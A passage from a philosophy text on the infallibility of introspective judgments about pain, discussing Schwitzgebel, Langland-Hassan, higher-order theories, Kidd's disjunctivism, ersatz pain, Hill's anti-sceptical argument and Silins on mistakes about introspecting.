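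This is a good reason to deny that all judgments about current experience are empty. But Jack learns something because he recognizes a *kind* of shape, which also means he could be wrong, for instance if Jill's drawing is slightly flattened. Chalmers points out that Jack might never have seen a circle before and might form the concept on the spot. Barz's tomato example shows that Jack could still be wrong, since he could form the concept of a perfect circle from an imperfect drawing. If Mary's concept R refers to a kind of experience, she learns something about her experience by applying it but could make a similar mistake. She can't be wrong if R refers only to the very experience she is having, but then it is harder to say what she has learned.

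Gertler answers that these judgments give people a substantive grasp of their experiences. Someone who attends to a pinch uses its felt quality to form a conception of it, so she knows more than just that she has some sensation or other. Gertler also bases the value of this knowledge on its especially strong justification, not its infallibility. A judgment such as "I am uttering something now" could lack that justification even though it is always true.

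For the pledge, "I am feeling *this*" is less empty than "I am feeling something" because it directs his attention to the sensation he must examine to correct himself. But he still has to classify the sensation, which the infallible judgment doesn't do. Caporuscio seems right that such judgments convey very little.

Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, look for a valuable kind of introspection that doesn't involve judgment. They distinguish introspecting *that* one is hungry, which requires the concept of hunger and can be put into words, from introspecting the hunger itself, which requires no concept. Someone who smells durian for the first time, for example, can appreciate what the experience is like before she has any concept of it. They argue that the usual evidence against introspection concerns only introspecting *that* something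 is so, and that introspecting an experience itself may even be infallible.

Their distinction fits the pledge's case well. If the sensation he is introspecting is one of cold, then he is introspecting a sensation of cold, whatever he thinks it is. He may still wrongly judge that he is in pain. But introspecting a sensation without applying a concept isn't true or false, so it can't be infallible in the sense the infallibility thesis requires. Such introspection may help justify his later judgment that he feels cold, though Giustina and Kriegel only sketch this possibility.

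### Mistakes that last longer than a moment

Schwitzgebel thinks most critics of infallibility have been too timid. They usually describe mistakes that are brief or made under stress, like the pledge's. He argues that people make gross and lasting mistakes about their current experience, even when they reflect calmly.

One of Schwitzgebel's examples is anger. His wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely examines himself, finds no anger and denies it, but says that she is usually right. Another example is vision. Many people think that an area perhaps thirty degrees wide looks sharp to them at any one moment. But if they stare straight ahead and slowly move a playing card in from the side, they are surprised at how close to the centre it must be before they can read it. People see fine detail only in an area about as wide as a thumbnail at arm's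 length. Schwitzgebel suspects that they think everything looks sharp because they turn their eyes to each thing as they ask themselves about it.

He grants that some judgments are obvious. When someone looks at a bright red object in good light, it is hard to imagine that she is wrong about having an experience of red. But he thinks her judgment about the experience is no more certain than her judgment that the object is there. If we take seriously the possibility that she is dreaming, or that neurosurgeons are manipulating her brain, then she might also judge that she is having an experience of red when she isn't. A defender of Infallibility7 can accept this, because the neurosurgeons could produce a judgment that used her standing concept of red, but not one that contained the experience they had suppressed.

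Tim Bayne examines Schwitzgebel's arguments in *Introspective Insecurity*. He says he wants to point out overlooked complications more than to take sides, but he defends a kind of optimism. He accepts that some cases are hard for introspection, but sees no reason to generalize from those rather than from the easy ones. We would need to know what makes some cases hard and others easy before drawing conclusions about introspection as a whole.

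Bayne thinks emotions may be hard to introspect because the feelings in boredom, anxiety and irritation overlap, so our words for them don't match distinct experiences. He also distinguishes the general belief that a wide area looks sharp from a judgment about how the card looks now. The experiment casts doubt on the general belief, but participants correctly report that the card looks unclear. So the evidence that they were wrong about their visual experience depends partly on trusting their current reports of it.

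This is a reasonable defence of much ordinary introspection, and strong pains are presumably among the easy cases. But Bayne defends the reliability of introspection, not its infallibility. Kriegel, who defends the limited thesis with Horgan, makes a much more modest claim about introspection in general, comparing it to the grasp of the world that creatures would have if they could only smell. Schwitzgebel's *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener* points out that this is far from Descartes's view. Such creatures couldn't check a smell by looking. The blindfolded pledge is similarly limited, since he can check his first judgment only by attending to the sensation again.

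## Theories on which seeming to feel pain is enough to be in pain

Accounts on which a judgment contains the sensation it is about rule out error in "I am feeling *this*" but not in "I am in pain". To rule out error in the second judgment too, a defender of infallibility could look for a theory of pain, or of consciousness in general, on which nobody can seem to be in pain without being in pain. Galen Strawson, whom Shabasson quotes in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (2024), wrote that "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain". Most people will agree if "seem" means felt appearance, but on that reading the claim doesn't make the pledge's belief that he was in pain true if he felt only cold. The defender needs a theory that explains why *believing* that one is in pain, or something close to believing it, is enough to be in pain.

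### Pain as a sensation that one judges unpleasant

Langland-Hassan rejects the argument from appearance and reality, but he thinks another argument gives infallibility its best chance. People usually say "I am in pain" to tell others that they are having a sensation they find unpleasant. Perhaps, then, being in pain just is having a sensation one judges to be unpleasant, whether or not it is unpleasant in itself.

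Suppose two people walk towards a fire and feel the same growing heat, but one begins to find it painful while the other still finds it soothing. There is no obvious point at which warmth must turn into pain, so it would be strange to insist that one of them is mistaken. On Langland-Hassan's proposal both are right, because the person who finds the heat painful is in pain and the other is not.

Let p again stand for "Ruth is in pain" and Bp for "Ruth believes that she is in pain", and let J stand for "Ruth judges one of her current sensations to be unpleasant". Infallibility then follows from two claims:

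1. □(p ↔ J): being in pain is having a sensation that one judges unpleasant.
2. □(Bp ↔ J): believing that one is in pain is making that same judgment.
3. Therefore, □(Bp ↔ p).

Step 3 rules out false positives and also entails self-intimation. To rule out false negatives, the defender has to add that nobody who believes she is *not* in pain judges any of her sensations unpleasant at the same time. With that premise added, if Ruth believes she is not in pain, J is false, so by step 1 she is not in pain.

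On this proposal, the pledge was in pain until he changed his mind, even if his sensation stayed the same. He was right when he thought "I am in pain," and right a moment later when he thought "I am not in pain." But if he also concluded that he had never been in pain, he was wrong. Hill, by contrast, thought the pledge was correcting a mistake when he changed his mind.

The proposal doesn't rule out every mistake about present sensations, either. Suppose the ice felt pleasant, as it might on a hot day, but fright made the pledge judge it unpleasant. He would be right that he was in pain but wrong about what his sensation was like. A defender could reply that no sensation is unpleasant in itself, so the pledge had nothing to get wrong. But then it is hard to say what someone judges when she judges a sensation unpleasant.

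Ruth's unnoticed ache is also a problem, because she hasn't judged it at all. Langland-Hassan suggests that a sensation could count as a pain if the person *would* judge it unpleasant were her attention drawn to it. He thinks this allows for unnoticed pains and still guarantees that people's judgments about being in pain are true. The pledge's case suggests that it doesn't guarantee this. When he attends to his sensation, he decides that it is a sensation of cold. If he also finds it harmless and not unpleasant, then by the new definition it may never have been a pain, in which case his first judgment was false. A defender could say that whenever a person makes a judgment, it settles whether she is in pain, but this looks like a rule designed to save infallibility.

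In *The idols of inner-sense*, Kidd (2014) observes that he can't make himself feel pain by committing himself to the idea that he feels it. This suggests that people normally judge a sensation unpleasant because it already hurts. It isn't a decisive objection to Langland-Hassan, though, since people can't choose to judge a sensation unpleasant any more than they can choose to believe that it's raining.

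### Nausea, babies and people who laugh at pain

Nausea is unpleasant but doesn't seem to be a pain. Langland-Hassan answers that it could be one, because it is unpleasant and indicates that something is wrong in the body. Throbbing, burning and sharp pains feel very different from each other and may have little else in common.

This answer undermines the infallibility it is meant to defend. A seasick passenger may say "I'm not in pain, I just feel sick". If nausea is a pain, her belief is false. Likewise, the pledge may still find the ice unpleasant after recognizing the feeling as cold. He would then still be in pain while believing that he isn't. The defender could say that the passenger uses "pain" in a narrower sense, but most people use the word in that sense, including when they ask whether the pledge was in pain.

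Newborn babies and many animals presumably lack the concept of unpleasantness, so it's unclear how they could judge a sensation unpleasant. Langland-Hassan replies that animals might assess their states without using concepts. He adds that they may still suffer even if they don't have pain of the human sort. The same replies could apply to a baby who screams when her heel is pricked.

But if disliking a sensation without any concepts is enough for a baby to be in pain, it should be enough for an adult. An adult could then dislike a sensation in this way while believing that she wasn't in pain, so there would be no guarantee against false negatives. The other reply implies that the baby suffers from the needle but isn't in pain as adults are, which is hard to accept.

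People with *pain asymbolia*, a condition that follows certain brain injuries, describe harmful stimuli as painful but don't mind them, and may even laugh. Langland-Hassan suggests that they may not be in pain, since it would be odd to be in pain and not want it to stop. But if they sincerely believe they are in pain without judging the sensation unpleasant, step 2 of the argument is false. The defender has to say either that they don't believe what they seem to be saying, or that they mean something else by "pain".

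Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler described the opposite case in 1999. After damage to part of his brain, a patient could hardly say where a normally painful stimulus was or what it felt like, but it clearly distressed him and he wanted to avoid it. If pain requires a distinctive sensation as well as distress, he might wrongly believe that he was in pain. Langland-Hassan is inclined to say that such a person is in pain, because the distress matters more than the missing sensation.

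A person might also judge that she is in pain while having no sensation or distress. Langland-Hassan replies that a state that caused no distress might not count as the belief that one is in *intense* pain. This reply resembles Lewis's proposal about beliefs, and it doesn't extend easily to mild pains, which people can have without being distressed. Langland-Hassan concedes that his case is "less than conclusive". It establishes infallibility about being in pain only if "pain" covers whatever a person judges unpleasant, which is not quite what the word ordinarily means.

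### Higher-order theories and the dental patient

On *higher-order theories*, a mental state is conscious only when the person represents herself as being in it. David Rosenthal, one of their best-known defenders, thinks that this representation is a thought. Higher-order theorists use this idea to explain *blindsight*. A person with blindsight says that she sees nothing in part of her visual field, but when experimenters make her guess what is there, she is right far more often than chance would predict. Higher-order theorists think that she has visual states but doesn't represent herself as having them.

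On a higher-order theory, in Kidd's notation, someone is conscious at a given time if and only if she has a higher-order representation M* of herself as being in a state M. M normally helps to cause M*, but M* could occur without M, and by this definition she would still be conscious.

Rosenthal's example is a dental patient who seems to feel pain when the drilling starts, although the anaesthetic is working. According to Rosenthal, she feels fear and the vibration of the drill, and represents herself as being in pain. Once the dentist reassures her that the anaesthetic is working, she no longer seems to feel pain, but she remembers that she did. In Rosenthal's words, quoted by Kidd, there was for a moment "something it's like to be in a state that one is not actually in".

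Whether the patient was in pain depends on what "pain" means. If it means the sensory state M, she had none, so her belief that she was in pain was false. If it means any state of mind that feels like pain to the person, she was in pain, because M* is enough to produce one. Rosenthal chooses the first meaning, so his theory allows false positives.

A defender of infallibility could use "pain" to mean any experience that feels like pain. The pledge's frightened thought "I am in pain" might be a higher-order thought of the kind Rosenthal describes, and having it would then be enough to make his experience feel like pain. His belief would be true even if the ice caused only a sensation of cold. But this works only if the thought in which he judges that he is in pain is also the one that makes him conscious of his sensation. If the two thoughts are separate, he could be conscious of a feeling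 of cold and still misjudge it as pain.

Kidd distinguishes *inner illusion* from *reflective misrepresentation*. In an inner illusion, the awareness that makes someone conscious misrepresents her mental state. In reflective misrepresentation, she misjudges an experience when she introspects. The patient might have misjudged the pressure and vibration, then judged more carefully after the dentist reassured her. This explanation would be much like Hill's account of the pledge.

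Kidd finds this explanation implausible because the patient isn't puzzling over how to describe her experience when she feels a sudden, searing pain. But people can classify a sensation without puzzling over it, as the pledge seems to do. Kidd also says that the anaesthetic prevents the patient from really feeling pain. This is doubtful. A local anaesthetic blocks signals from the tooth, but phantom limbs show that people can be in pain without signals from the part that seems to hurt. The patient's fear might have produced a real pain that went away when she calmed down.

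### When the awareness doesn't match the sensation

In 1998 Karen Neander raised an objection based on such mismatches. Higher-order theories seem to give two states separate roles, with the sensation supplying the quality and the higher-order representation making it conscious. Suppose the patient has a sensation of vibration but represents herself as having a pain. If her experience is like pain, the sensation contributes nothing to what it is like. If it is like vibration, the representation doesn't determine how it seems to her. Rosenthal accepts that it is like pain, but then it's unclear why the theory needs the sensation at all.

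Shabasson makes a similar objection with an imaginary machine. On one setting, a person is in an agonizing state for ten minutes but is aware of it as highly pleasurable. On the other, she is in a pleasurable state but is aware of it as agonizing. Her later memories and reports match her awareness. Shabasson expects readers to choose the setting on which they would be aware of pleasure, and infers that the underlying state would make no difference to what the ten minutes were like.

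Shabasson also describes two anaesthetics. One prevents pain, while the other lets the painful state occur but blocks all awareness of it. He thinks a patient would have no reason to care which one she received. He uses these cases to argue that consciousness, as most philosophers understand it, doesn't exist, but a person can accept his verdicts about the cases without accepting that conclusion.

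The machine helps a defender of infallibility less than it seems to. If "aware of it as pleasurable" means that the ten minutes *feel* pleasurable, the choice is easy, but the case then has no bearing on mere belief, which is what the pledge's case concerns. If it means only that the person *believes* she feels pleasure, many people would refuse to spend ten minutes in agony with a false belief about it.

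Some philosophers hope to avoid mismatches by building the higher-order representation into the conscious state itself. These *self-representational* theories hold that a conscious pain represents itself as well as the body. Josh Weisberg objected that mismatches are still possible, because the part of the state that represents the pain could misrepresent the rest, just as a label printed on a jar can be wrong about the contents.

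### Kidd's two answers

In 2011 Kidd replied to Weisberg that the self-representation built into a conscious state can't misrepresent that state. He described this infallibility as *contingent*, because it depends on how conscious states are put together rather than on logic. This could explain why nobody ever has an inner illusion, but it doesn't establish the infallibility thesis, which says that mistakes are impossible. It also covers only the awareness built into an experience, so the pledge might be accurately aware of a feeling of cold and then wrongly judge that it was pain.

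Kidd (2014) allows for inner illusions, such as a headache that seems to vanish while something exciting distracts the sufferer. He accepts that in most such cases the person still feels the pain faintly at the edge of attention. But he cites evidence that some general anaesthetics affect higher parts of the brain while leaving pain-related activity in lower parts unchanged. He thinks a distraction might likewise remove awareness of a headache without removing the headache.

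Kidd models his new view on a theory of perception called *disjunctivism*. Someone might see a lemon, then a piece of soap carved to look exactly like one, and notice no difference. Disjunctivists say that these experiences differ in kind although they seem the same. Kidd says the same of inner awareness. When it works properly, awareness of a pain depends on that pain for its existence, but when it goes wrong, it can produce a counterfeit that seems the same and doesn't depend on any pain.

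| Theory | What makes a person conscious | If the dental patient has no pain |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order theory | She represents herself as being in a state, whether or not she is in it | Her experience can still be like pain |
| Traditional self-representational theory | She represents herself as being in a state, she is in it, and the representation depends on it | She can't be conscious of a pain, though she may misjudge another sensation |
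| Kidd's later theory | Either her awareness depends on a state she is in, or she merely seems to be in that state | She may have a counterfeit awareness of pain |

Kidd thinks his later theory explains why people rarely doubt their own experience in the way they can doubt the outside world. We can easily imagine a deceiver giving us false beliefs about everything around us, but it is much harder to make sense of being wrong about *all* of our current experiences. According to Kidd, higher-order theories can't explain this difference, because if the same awareness can occur with or without the state it represents, it could occur without that state every time.

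Kidd's own view is that genuine awareness guarantees the truth of an introspective belief that merely takes over its content. An obvious objection is that a person can't tell genuine awareness from a counterfeit. Kidd answers that someone with genuine awareness still has all the evidence she needs, even if she would have noticed no difference had it been counterfeit. This is a reasonable view about knowledge, but it doesn't rule out a mistake by the pledge, who may have had a counterfeit or may have misclassified a genuine awareness of cold. Kidd keeps the ordinary meaning of "pain" and gives up infallibility.

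### A state that does everything pain does except hurt

Philosophers have also imagined *ersatz pain*, a state that has the same causes and effects as pain but doesn't hurt. Injuries would cause it, and it would make people wince, complain and believe they were in pain. It is the opposite of Barz's "prain", which feels like pain but has the wrong causes and effects.

If ersatz pain is possible, the infallibility thesis is false. A person who had it would believe that she was in pain when she wasn't, and unlike the pledge, she couldn't correct herself by attending more calmly. A defender of the thesis can reply by appealing to theories that define pain by how a person assesses or represents her state. Langland-Hassan's proposal implies that the ersatz state would be a real pain if it was a sensory state and she judged it unpleasant. A higher-order theory implies that it would be like pain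 for her if it caused her to represent herself as being in pain. Anyone who is sure that a state could cause all these beliefs without hurting therefore has a reason to reject both theories. It is difficult to be sure, though, because nobody who had been in such a state could remember it as painless.

Hill discusses whether the possibility of ersatz pain would prevent people from *knowing* that they are in pain. A sceptic argues that Ruth can't know her toothache is a real pain because she can't rule out that a demon has secretly replaced her capacity for pain with a capacity for ersatz pain.

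Familiar arguments for scepticism about the external world rely on a gap between how things appear and how they are. A brain in a vat, fed by a computer, could have exactly the sense experiences that Ruth has when she looks at a tree, so those experiences seem to fit both possibilities equally well. Hill thinks that her toothache is different:

1. Ruth has introspective evidence for a belief about her sensations if she has a sensation that confirms it.
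2. Her toothache is a real pain, so it confirms her belief that she is in pain.
3. It doesn't equally support the demon hypothesis, because if the hypothesis were true she would have no real pain.
4. So her toothache gives her decisive evidence against the hypothesis, even if she can't put this into an argument.
5. To deny that she has this evidence, the sceptic must claim that she isn't in pain.
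6. That is a factual claim about her mind, but a sceptic is supposed to challenge people's justification without taking a view on the facts.

The sceptic may reply that Ruth must not only have the evidence but also be able to recognize every situation in which she would lack it, and that she wouldn't recognize ersatz pain as one. Hill answers that this requirement is far too strong. A man in a bath can be fully justified in believing that he is in one, although he wouldn't notice the lack of evidence if he were unconscious or if Alzheimer's disease had destroyed the relevant concepts.

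If the sceptic limited the requirement to situations in which the person's mind is working properly, it wouldn't count against Ruth. The demon's victim constantly misclassifies her own states and misremembers her past pains, so her mind isn't working properly. Hill does accept that Ruth must be able to rule out the demon hypothesis with the evidence and abilities she *actually* has, and thinks she meets this condition simply by being in pain.

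Hill's argument is persuasive if the question is whether someone with a real toothache can know that she has one. It is less reassuring to someone who wonders whether her toothache is real, since the demon's victim could reason the same way and reach a false conclusion. But Hill doesn't need to convince the victim. His argument is compatible with fallibility, and it doesn't change the meaning of "pain".

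If the pledge felt only cold, he had no pain to serve as evidence, so on Hill's account introspection didn't justify his belief that he was in pain. This conflicts with self-warrant, the view Alston preferred, on which believing that one is in pain is enough to be justified in believing it.

### Being deceived about introspection itself

In *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, Silins asks whether people can also be wrong about *when* they are introspecting, and he uses the pledge to show that this matters for infallibility. A defender of infallibility could reply that the pledge's false belief that he is in pain came from expectation, not introspection. Silins then imagines a more reflective pledge who has studied the philosophy of mind, and who judges by introspection that he formed his belief about pain by introspection. If that judgment is true, his introspective belief about pain is false, and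 otherwise the judgment itself is a false introspective belief.

A defender could reply that introspection doesn't reveal how people form their beliefs. Silins doubts this, because someone who consciously reasons her way to a conclusion seems to know by introspection that she has done so. His argument is good against the view that people are infallible about *all* their mental states. A defender who claims infallibility only about sensations can avoid it, because the reflective pledge's second belief is about another belief rather than a sensation.

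Silins also discusses an experiment that Brian Wansink and colleagues published in 2005. Some participants had soup from bowls that secretly refilled. They ate 73% more than people with ordinary bowls but gave similar ratings of their hunger and fullness. Silins thinks they probably felt fuller than the others but judged their hunger by how much they seemed to have eaten. If so, they didn't introspect, although they would probably have said that they did.

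The sight of the bowl might instead have changed how full they *felt*, just as the threat of a razor might make a cold touch hurt. Silins finds this less likely because the difference in how much they ate was so large. He warns that Wansink's research practices have drawn serious criticism, though the critics he cites didn't directly challenge this experiment.

Silins argues that even if people are sometimes deceived in this way, that doesn't mean they never know when they are introspecting. Readers can still learn about an earthquake from a newspaper that misspells names. Frequent errors would be more worrying, but they might be limited to difficult cases. If forged hundred-dollar bills were everywhere, people could still recognize a penny. Similarly, people might often misjudge how hungry they are but still know, when they are starving, that they have introspected.

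A sceptic could argue instead that people must rule out every possibility of error. Silins replies with the example of someone who has never heard of allyl hexanoate, a compound that gives things a pineapple flavour. She knows that her chewing gum doesn't taste of pineapple, and she needn't rule out the presence of the compound to know this. Likewise, most people with toothache have never heard of ersatz pain, and they needn't rule it out to know that their teeth hurt. A philosopher who has heard of ersatz pain can't give that answer, so she needs one like Hill's.
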